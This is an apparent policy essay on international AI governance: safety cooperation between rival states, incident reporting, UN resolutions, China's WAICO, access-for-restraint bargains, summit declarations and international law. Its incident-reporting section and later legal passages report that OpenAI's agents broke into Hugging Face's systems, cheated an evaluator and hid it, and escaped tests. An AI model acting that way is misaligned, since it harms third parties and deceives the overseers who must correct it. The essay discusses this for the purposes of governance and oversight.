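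Sharing is riskier between rival states. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint work in a given area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Research on verification and shared protocols looked most suitable. For example, a method for confirming how a company has used its chips is useful to both sides and need not improve anyone's models.

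By the same reasoning, tests for the most dangerous abilities are among the hardest things to share. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen lists the steps that matter, which would interest anyone trying to make one. This limits how far China and the United States could adopt common tests, but they could still agree on how many attempts to allow, how to count refusals and how to report uncertainty. These details of protocol account for much of what went wrong in the example above, and agreeing on them would reveal nothing about pathogens.

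### Telling others when something goes wrong

The break-in at Hugging Face shows why the remaining goal, prompt reports of serious incidents, needs international rules. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) reports that the company had already gone to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. For at least five days, people outside the two companies could reasonably have taken the attack for ordinary crime, and anyone else under attack from the same source would not have known whom to call.

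The first explanation was also incomplete. OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which it updated in August and September. A register that allowed only one report, filed in July, would have listed a cyberattack but not the misaligned behavior that makes the incident important to AI researchers.

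Aviation, whose practices the UN panel reviewed, already addresses both problems. Under international rules, the state where an aircraft crashes notifies the states that registered, operated, designed and built it. The investigating state sends a preliminary report within 30 days and aims to publish a final one within a year. Investigations aim to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, which makes people more willing to talk. A similar system for AI could require notice to the developer's and victim's governments within days, followed by a fuller account once investigators understand the cause.

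States would first have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. If they count only incidents that harm people outside the company, a developer would not have to report an agent that cheats its evaluator and hides it. OpenAI's agents did this, and a warning could have helped other developers. But developers may file too many reports for anyone to read if states require one for every such case. As a compromise, states could require a report whenever a system deliberately gets around a safeguard or conceals having done so, whether or not it causes damage.

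There is a good argument for pooling the reports, because the panel found that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Three American states have passed laws that call for public reports of safety incidents, and OpenAI supports all three in its *public policy agenda*. However, a report to a state office in California does not reach a hospital in Kenya that uses the same model. Companies also have reasons not to report incidents, since a report can reveal an unfixed weakness to criminals and invite lawsuits. If the United States and China shared reports, each might also use the other's as intelligence.

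### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026 the heads of the companies on both sides of the break-in spoke to the UN Security Council, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at a meeting France had called. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Amodei asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models are capable of, and to establish common standards for testing and for dealing with loss of control and misuse. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments would have to cooperate even with rival countries, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Both wanted to keep the power of AI from concentrating in one company or country.

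Apart from the ban on biological weapons, Amodei mostly asks for shared measurement, which would lead to incident reporting only indirectly. For instance, a common standard for loss of control would have to define the term, and governments could then require companies to report whatever met the definition. The companies could do some of this without the Council by agreeing to publish their test set-ups in a common format, or to warn one another within a day when an agent escapes.

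The Council took no joint position that would answer them. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". His objection does not rule out common tests, because an existing network that the American institute helped to found already runs them.

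### Does shared study delay action?

Critics can object that governments like shared study because it is easy. Funding a report lets a minister appear to act, and companies that fear rules can always ask for more evidence first. Since the Bletchley summit, governments have commissioned two editions of one scientific report, created a panel to write another and held a conference to discuss it, but they still have no common limit on what a frontier model may do.

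The speed of AI development makes this worse. The UN panel has warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. It published its brief on the break-in two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a UN body, but the Dialogue that is supposed to use the panel's work won't meet until more than seven months after that. Companies may have released several new models by then.

Defenders reply that other international regimes began with agreed science. The ozone treaties are the best example. In 1985 states signed a convention in Vienna that mainly committed them to do research and exchange information. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The convention had given them a place to negotiate and a body of evidence that all of them accepted.

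The history supports the critics in one respect, though, because states agreed to the cuts in Montreal before scientists had established what caused the hole over Antarctica. On climate change, governments founded their scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework convention in 1992, but global emissions have risen a great deal since. Agreed science was useful in both cases, but it was not enough to make states act.

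The objection is strongest against another general assessment and weakest against incident reporting, which is already a form of action and produces evidence that panels could not get otherwise. Comparable tests fall in between. They cause delay if governments wait for perfect methods, but governments could decide now how they would respond if a model crossed a given threshold, and let the institutes keep improving the test.

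## Sharing the benefits of AI and the capacity to govern it

To take part in joint testing and incident reporting, a government needs people who can run a test or act on a report. Many governments lack such people, and they have more pressing problems than the risk that a model in California escapes its developer's control. When they negotiate about AI safety, they want to know what an agreement will do for their own countries' development.

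Only 37 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2023, compared with 91 per cent in Europe, according to UN telecommunications agency figures cited in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank. The World Internet Conference found in 2025 that technologically advanced countries care more about breakthroughs, competition and security, while developing countries care more about affordable access, skills and local uses.

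A government may also fear that safety rules will work as trade barriers, since licences burden small companies most. People also die for lack of AI, and a health minister has no reason to give those deaths less weight than deaths from an AI accident. The leading states can rightly answer that a loss of control over AI would hurt poor countries too, but for a country with no frontier developers, that is mainly a reason for other countries to restrain theirs.

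### Three separate requests

Countries without frontier AI ask for access to models and computing power, for skills and institutions, and for a say in the rules.

Suppose a hospital in Zambia uses an American model to read chest X-rays. The company can end the hospital's access by raising the price or closing the account. Zambia needs radiologists and statisticians to find out whether the model misses more disease in Zambian patients than in American ones, and a regulator with the power to withdraw the tool. These skills and institutions take years to build, but no foreign supplier can take them away. Zambia would also have a say in the rules if it took part when states decide which errors the company must report. To allow this, the leading countries would have to give up some influence but no technology.

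A country can have any one of these without the others. It might sit on every UN committee but have hardly any computers, or have excellent engineers who must follow standards written elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was talking about the third request when he said in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

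### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States introduced the first, Resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. China led the second, Resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*.

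| | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that speeds up the Sustainable Development Goals | More capacity in developing countries to build, use and benefit from AI |
| Role of safety | A quality AI must have if it is to serve development | A condition that capacity-building should respect |
| Most specific requests | Testing before deployment; ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents; labels for AI-generated content | Training courses, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres |
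| Money | More funding, no amount | More funding, no amount |
| Follow-up | More discussion | A report by the Secretary-General, within existing resources |

Both resolutions begin with the same commitment, to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries", so even the American text doesn't treat safety as a goal on its own. In that text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), member states stress that safety standards must "promote, not hinder" fair access to AI's benefits. This directly addresses the fear of trade barriers, and a country could quote it against any licence that small companies can't afford.

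The Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is more ambitious about who should make AI. It says that member states should have equal opportunities to design and develop the technology as well as use it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American resolution as more general. He thanked the United States for its help but strongly criticised a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI. China could cite the Chinese-led resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment" against such restrictions. But the American text contains the same phrase, so each country could sign the other's resolution and still interpret the phrase in its own way.

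Neither resolution covers military AI or mentions loss of control. The American one mentions human oversight, but its examples concern people who want a human to review an automated decision about them. Both call for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, complained that the American text sets out no way to achieve the changes it describes. It also complained that the text overlooks open research and open source, which it considers the best ways to reduce AI's risks. It argues that openness lets many people test a system and fix its faults. This works for ordinary bugs, but less well for a model that is dangerous because it follows a criminal's instructions.

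### China's action plan and its new organisation

China has since gone further than resolutions. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University. The World Internet Conference describes China's recent policy documents, including the plan, as balancing development with safety through technical supervision, support for industry and international cooperation. The plan is a Chinese document and does not bind other states, but WAICO is based on an international agreement that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

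The agreement sets up a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists three priorities: building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. Members would promote safe and ethical AI, but none of these priorities requires them to limit what anyone builds.

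By November 2026 the World AI Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members but was not yet fully running. According to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, China was the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry promised to get the organisation working with a focus on the Global South.

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. Much depends on which help arrives first. If a country's ministries have already bought Chinese systems and trained their staff on them, voting for a different standard later would be expensive, even with an equal vote in the Council.

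### What governments without frontier developers ask for

Ethiopia's innovation ministry linked the country's membership in WAICO to its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, and praised the aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry mentioned safety as one property of a technology it wants more of. Zambia has taken a more active part by co-hosting a high-level UN meeting with China on narrowing the AI divide, as a follow-up to Resolution 78/311 (UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*).

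A wider group of governments sponsored Resolution 78/265. The March 2024 draft had 55 sponsors, including ten African states, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru and the Maldives. They asked for technology transfer, technical assistance and financing to be provided "urgently", and for help in using data and computing power. They also asked for support for workers harmed by AI, especially in the least developed countries. Sponsoring a text is weaker evidence of what a government wants than drafting one, since a state may have sponsored this one mainly for two of its thirteen paragraphs.

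Seven of these sponsors later joined WAICO: Brazil, Georgia, Kenya, Serbia, South Africa, Uzbekistan and Zambia. Kenya and South Africa also signed the September 2026 call for human control of frontier AI. These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between the American, Chinese and European initiatives, and a country that needs help has good reason to accept it from everyone. South Asia is more divided. Pakistan was a founding member of WAICO, but India was not on the list of members in August 2026, six months after the New Delhi summit adopted its own declaration.

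### A bargain of access for restraint

If these countries want technology and the leading states want safety rules that apply everywhere, a trade looks possible. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. It would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks, and include all countries in decisions about its future. A country with little interest in reducing the risks could join for the other two aims.

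It matters that countries without frontier developers take part, because a company that can't train a dangerous model at home might do it in a country outside the treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group start, but want the safety protocol to apply to every state eventually.

A hypothetical country has 50 million people, a national income of $100 billion and no frontier developer. As its side of the trade, the treaty would require it to ban the training of models above a threshold, open its data centres to inspectors, and keep local businesses from running powerful open models until evaluators had cleared them.

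| What the country gives up each year | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Cost of a licensing office and inspections | $10 million |
| Data-centre investment that may go elsewhere (20% chance of losing $100 million) | $20 million |
| Benefits of powerful open models that arrive late or never | $90 million |
| Chance of a frontier industry of its own (1% chance of $1 billion) | $10 million |
| Total | $130 million |

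Joining would also make the country safer, but because safety is close to a global public good, the country would be almost as safe if everyone else joined and it didn't. It therefore needs something in return for joining.

Suppose the leading states offer free use of models and computing power with a list price of $150 million a year. The country has few engineers and an unreliable electricity supply, so it can use only 40 per cent, worth $60 million, and should refuse. If the leading states instead spend $50 million of the same budget on training engineers and evaluators, the country might be able to use 85 per cent of the remaining $100 million. If the training is worth the $50 million it costs, the package is worth $135 million, and the country gains slightly by signing.

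That small gain disappears if the supply is insecure. If there is a one-in-four chance each year that a company or its government cuts off access, the $85 million falls to about $64 million and the whole package to $114 million. A guaranteed supply, or a vote on when anyone may suspend it, would be worth about $21 million a year to this country. Access alone is a poor offer, and adding the other two requests makes it much more worthwhile.

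The result depends most on the third row of the table. If the treaty restricted only the training of frontier models and left open models alone, the country would give up just $40 million, and even the first offer would cover that. Leading states could probably buy agreement to a narrow limit on training quite cheaply. Limits on what people may download and run would cost them far more, because these take away something the country already uses.

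A rival supplier could also undermine the deal. If China offered help worth $20 million a year with no limits attached, and the country had to choose, it would do better with China than with a treaty that leaves it $5 million ahead. To prevent this, the leading suppliers would have to attach the same conditions, but they now compete for the same partners.

Somebody has to pay for this, and a hundred such countries would cost $15 billion a year at list prices. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention one possible source, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. They argue that companies and states will accept redistribution more easily before the gains exist. But 1 per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion, so no company would owe anything until its profits exceeded that amount.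 A country that has to accept inspectors next year would reasonably want to be paid sooner.

The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every state joined, though many had other reasons to, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. An offer of access may therefore persuade countries that were unlikely to build the dangerous technology anyway, but fail to persuade the few that seriously want it.

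### Does sharing AI spread its dangers?

The obvious objection is that a treaty meant to reduce danger would make powerful AI more widely available. Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves warn that AI could enable terrorists, criminal groups, rogue states and careless people to do severe harm, and that defences may not keep up.

How serious this is depends on what states share. Giving Zambia a vote spreads no capability, and training evaluators spreads very little if it leaves out the tests for biological weapons. The main problem is access to the models themselves. Nobody can recall an open model, but when people use a model on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. Supporters of sharing can reply that the treaty should offer only this supervised access.

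Supervision would stop some misuse, but it would also block harmless requests. Suppose users in the member countries send 10 million requests a day, of which ten come from people seeking help with a weapon. A filter that catches nine of those ten and wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day. Many of the blocked users would be people such as vaccine researchers, whose questions resemble those of somebody making a pathogen. The developer could relax the filter for approved laboratories, but this would again require competent local institutions to vouch for them.

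Supervised access also falls short of what many governments want. A foreign company can see a ministry's requests and cut off its access. The ministry can use AI, but Resolution 78/311 refers to equal opportunities to design and develop it. A jointly managed regional data centre might help, with agreed rules on who may read the records and when access may end. However, suppliers would have to give up some control over their most valuable products, and they may well refuse.

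Another reply is to share only what is safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest four tiers of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop the most extreme kind until sufficient safety measures existed. A model that recognises crop disease would belong in the lowest tier, so countries could share it freely. States can also share what AI produces. For example, if the joint laboratory used a very powerful model to design a malaria vaccine, it could share the vaccine worldwide without releasing the model.

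This would cover many of the needs that development ministers describe today. It would work less well if the best general-purpose models came to do much of the work in an economy, because countries limited to the lower tiers would fall further behind each year. They would also depend on the laboratory's members choosing to work on malaria rather than a disease of rich countries.

Refusing to share would not keep dangerous AI out of these countries either, since anyone with suitable computers can already download capable open models. A sharing programme therefore adds little danger if it shares older models, but could add much more if it shares the newest. A country without evaluators or an incident office may not notice misuse on its own territory. The World Internet Conference recommended in 2026 that countries share evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies. States could start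 on this without settling the argument over access. A team in Nairobi that can test a model's safeguards in Swahili would protect Kenyans, and could also find weaknesses that evaluators in London or San Francisco had missed.

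## How the proposals compare with existing declarations and agreements

Governments have been adopting texts about AI since 2019, and most of the goals discussed so far appear in them in some form. The eight texts that matter most for safety are a set of principles, a UN compact, five statements from a series of summits, and a treaty.

### Principles and a compact

The oldest text is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. They adopted the principles in 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Their five values are inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. Under the revised text, there should also be ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. Governments had therefore endorsed part of the idea of human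 control more than two years before the leaders' call of September 2026. The principles are not legally binding. China has not adopted them, but it accepted a G20 version in 2019.

The Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, covers topics ranging from internet access to data. On AI, it mainly commits states to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance. Both now exist, so this commitment is unusually easy to check.

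### The summit series

The British government named the first meeting, held in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. Later hosts chose other names: the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to identify the risks of frontier AI together and keep their shared scientific understanding up to date, according to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Each would also develop its own policies for these risks, and they accepted that national approaches might differ. They supported an international network for safety research and planned to meet again in 2024.

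The Seoul summit produced two main texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further by agreeing to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals ready for discussion at the French summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Declaration on Commitments to Address Severe AI Risks*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the same countries as the Bletchley Declaration, except that it adds Mexico and New Zealand and omits Brazil, China and Ireland.

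MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements. The leaders' text would have been awkward for China to sign, since the signatories promise to "protect and promote democratic values" and support a code of conduct that began in the G7. It is less clear why China did not join the ministers' text, which dealt with dangers China had acknowledged six months earlier.

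The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories set six priorities, ranging from wider access to AI to its effects on jobs and the environment. They also reported some practical projects, such as a platform for AI in the public interest and an observatory on the technology's energy use. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The United States gave no immediate reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

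All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Malay Mail (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as endorsers on the day the declaration came out. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, mostly to describe initiatives that the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize". One of these initiatives is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt.

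| Text | Who adopted it | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | OECD members and some other states | Yes | Yes | Only the G20 version |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (2024) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
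| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN General Assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 countries and two organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 90 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 countries and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Signed | Signed | No |

### The only treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. China took no part in the drafting, so it can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

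The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires parties to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each article sets an aim and leaves each state to decide how to meet it. For instance, every party must have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" and must ensure that someone is accountable for harm to people's rights. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, though they are not required to impose one. This is the nearest thing to a red line in any of the eight texts.

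The convention is not yet in force. According to the journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database entry, also titled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed only the EU's ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of its 27 member states has signed separately. Unless new countries sign, the three must come from 15 existing signatories, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Because of a three-month waiting period, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027 even if enough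 states ratified before the end of December 2026.

Article 3 of the convention excludes much of what the safety proposals cover. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

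A company that uses an unreleased model to develop the model's successor would therefore usually fall outside the convention. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because, although it began inside a company's training and tests, tests that let agents into other people's systems could interfere with the privacy of anyone whose data is there, so a court might well decide that the exemption no longer applied.

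States must apply the convention to public authorities, but they can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the same principles to them. Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU relies on its AI Act. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted whether anyone could enforce them effectively. This is a fair criticism of the convention as a safety agreement, though its negotiators were mainly writing a human rights treaty.

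### Proposals and agreements side by side

The table puts the same six questions to the eight texts and to the five families of proposals.

| Text or proposals | Whom does it bind? | To what outcome? | By when? | How would anyone measure it? | Who checks? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopted texts** | | | | | | |
| OECD AI Principles | Adhering states, politically | Trustworthy AI | No date | No measure | The OECD reports on how states apply them | Nothing |
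| Bletchley Declaration | Signatories, politically | Shared understanding of frontier risks; national policies | Next meeting in 2024 | No measure | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul Declaration | Signatories, politically | Safety institutes that cooperate | No date | No measure | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signatories, politically | Shared thresholds for severe risks | Proposals for the French summit | The thresholds, once agreed | Nobody | Nothing |
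| Global Digital Compact (AI part) | UN member states, politically | A scientific panel and a global dialogue | Talks on both to start in 2024–25 | Whether the two bodies exist | General Assembly | Nothing |
| Paris statement | Signatories, politically | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No date | No measure | Nobody | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration | Nobody; every initiative is voluntary | Wider access to AI and its benefits | No date | No measure | Nobody | Nothing |
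| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, legally | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | On entry into force | National reports, no numbers | A conference of the parties and national oversight bodies | A breach of international law, but no fixed penalty |
| **Proposals** | | | | | | |
| Complete sets of goals | Nobody yet | Readiness for advanced AI | No date | Readiness indicators in one case | Mostly nobody | At most a worse reputation |
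| Human control | Developers, through their governments | People can direct, oversee and stop AI | No date | Thresholds and safety cases in the scientists' plan | National authorities and an international body | Blocked training or lost market access in the scientists' plan |
| Red lines, slowdowns and halts | Mostly frontier developers | Some AI comes later or never | End of 2026 for red lines | Computing power, loss or dangerous abilities | Auditors and safety institutes in some plans | A pause or ban in some plans |
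| Common science, testing and reporting | Governments, institutes and developers | Comparable evidence and early warnings | Within days, for incidents | Test results with their set-ups | Other institutes, by rerunning tests | Nothing agreed |
| Sharing benefits and capacity | States with and without frontier AI | Access, skills and a say in the rules | No date | No agreed measure | A treaty body, in some plans | Either side could withdraw its half of the bargain |

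Few of the adopted texts set dates, and those dates are for meetings or talks. The Bletchley signatories agreed to meet again, and the Compact set a time for starting talks on two new bodies. Only the Seoul ministers gave themselves a deadline for work on safety, and it was for proposals to discuss. The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds they were supposed to discuss there, and the delegations published no agreement on them.

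No government has yet committed to a numerical target or limit. The Seoul ministers came closest, since a threshold for severe risk would have given states a measure to attach duties to later. The Compact's promise of a panel is simpler to check, but a panel can exist for years without making any model safer. The OECD collects examples of national policy, which show activity more than results. Parties to the convention will have to write reports, but without common indicators a government can describe its laws at length and leave out how well they work. Nearly all the numerical targets and limits are in the proposals, such as MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations on training runs.

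Only the convention is legally binding. A state that ratified it and then ignored it would breach international law, though the other parties could do little beyond negotiating and complaining. Some of the proposals are much stricter, since they would let a state or an international body halt a company's work on its next model.

Part of the explanation is that each detail negotiators specify gives some government a reason not to sign. Among the summit texts, the least demanding has the most endorsers, while the convention, the only one of the eight with legal force, has a single ratification and wide exemptions. But stronger or more specific wording doesn't always put governments off. Britain refused the Paris statement partly because it was too vague, and the 28 countries at Bletchley accepted stronger language about danger than the ten at Seoul did.

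### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

The Bletchley signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries, alongside problems of control.

The leaders in Seoul referred only to a "broad range of risks". Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit* reported that their ministers wrote of "severe risks" and gave two fairly specific examples: AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight. "Severe" is milder than "catastrophic", but the ministers were more precise about what they feared.

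By the Paris summit, the only risks the signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning false or misleading content. They praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm.

The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the 2026 New Delhi declaration. One of its sentences seems to be adapted from the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi, they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

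The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February 2026, before the delegations arrived, already contains the sentence about security aspects and is nearly identical to the final text. The wording about catastrophe was therefore not removed in a last-minute bargain at the summit, though earlier drafts may have been stronger.

The Bletchley declaration acknowledged catastrophic risk, and the New Delhi text left it out. New members can't account for the change either, because 26 of the 28 countries represented at Bletchley endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. However, the ruling parties in the United States and Britain had changed in between.

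### Did governments drop safety or move it?

The hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's name after the first meeting, and risk received less attention at each summit from Seoul onwards. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week of the India summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". These changes might suggest that governments lost interest in safety.

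But work on safety may have continued even where a summit text doesn't mention it. A meeting of 90 countries, most of which have no frontier developer, will naturally spend more time on access than a meeting of 28. Governments may also have left safety to specialists because a yearly meeting of leaders is a poor place to design a test. The leaders at Seoul annexed to their declaration the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which covers this kind of technical cooperation. The network of AI safety institutes began work six months later.

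Work that governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul is continuing, which supports the view that safety work moved elsewhere. Two scientific assessments continue the shared study of risks, and one of them has a UN mandate that did not exist in 2023. The network of institutes continues the joint research. Individual governments still write their own policies, as the Bletchley text allowed.

Governments moved the research to other bodies but, as far as these texts show, dropped the search for shared thresholds for severe risks. Neither the network nor the UN panel has the task of deciding how much risk is too much. Companies promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, but ministers had wanted common ones.

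The move also narrowed membership. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not a founding member of the network of institutes. More than 60 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text had never signed the Bletchley one, so their governments have not accepted in either text that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. The leaders' call of September 2026 and the Paris declaration that November brought safety back to the political level, but with far fewer signatures and without the United States or China.

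### What international law already requires

States also have duties that apply to AI, though they accepted them without AI in mind. In September 2026, the online forum Just Security published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), which treats technology executives' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. (Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department.) An earlier Just Security article argues for starting with the "foundational, technology-neutral tools" that states already have: international law, non-binding norms and ways of holding people accountable.

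If a model escapes from a company's test in one country and shuts down a hospital's computers in another, the first country's government is not automatically responsible. International law attributes a private company's acts to a state only in special cases, such as when the state directs them. But the government may be responsible for its own carelessness. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British destroyers, because Albania must have known about the mines and had warned nobody. The court found that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

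This duty is part of due diligence, the care that a state must take to prevent harm to others from its territory. In two recent court opinions on the environment, discussed on Columbia Law School's blog, judges rejected the idea that due diligence "depends largely on the discretion of a State". The factors that determine how much care is required include scientific and technological information, the risk of harm, and international rules and standards.

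If courts reasoned about AI in the same way, non-binding declarations could acquire some legal weight. A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration would find it hard to argue that nobody had foreseen catastrophic harm, even if it left that risk out of later declarations. If safety institutes widely adopted a testing method, courts could treat it as evidence of what a careful state does. This gives governments a reason to develop common standards even when they can't agree on a treaty, but cautious legal advisers may also want vaguer declarations as a result.

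There are serious doubts about whether the argument would succeed. The court opinions concern the environment, and states disagree about much more basic rules for computer networks. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) says that states dispute whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, because a state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but loses freedom to carry out its own. Knowledge would also be hard to prove, since a government may know that AI agents sometimes escape from tests without knowing that this company's agent was about to. The hospital's government might also have no court to go to, because the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both states, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent to its jurisdiction.

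Lawyers could reduce some of this uncertainty without a new treaty. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts that has issued several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations in areas such as health care and elections. More than 100 specialists signed each one, and the group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Such statements don't bind governments, but they make it harder for them to claim that international law doesn't apply.

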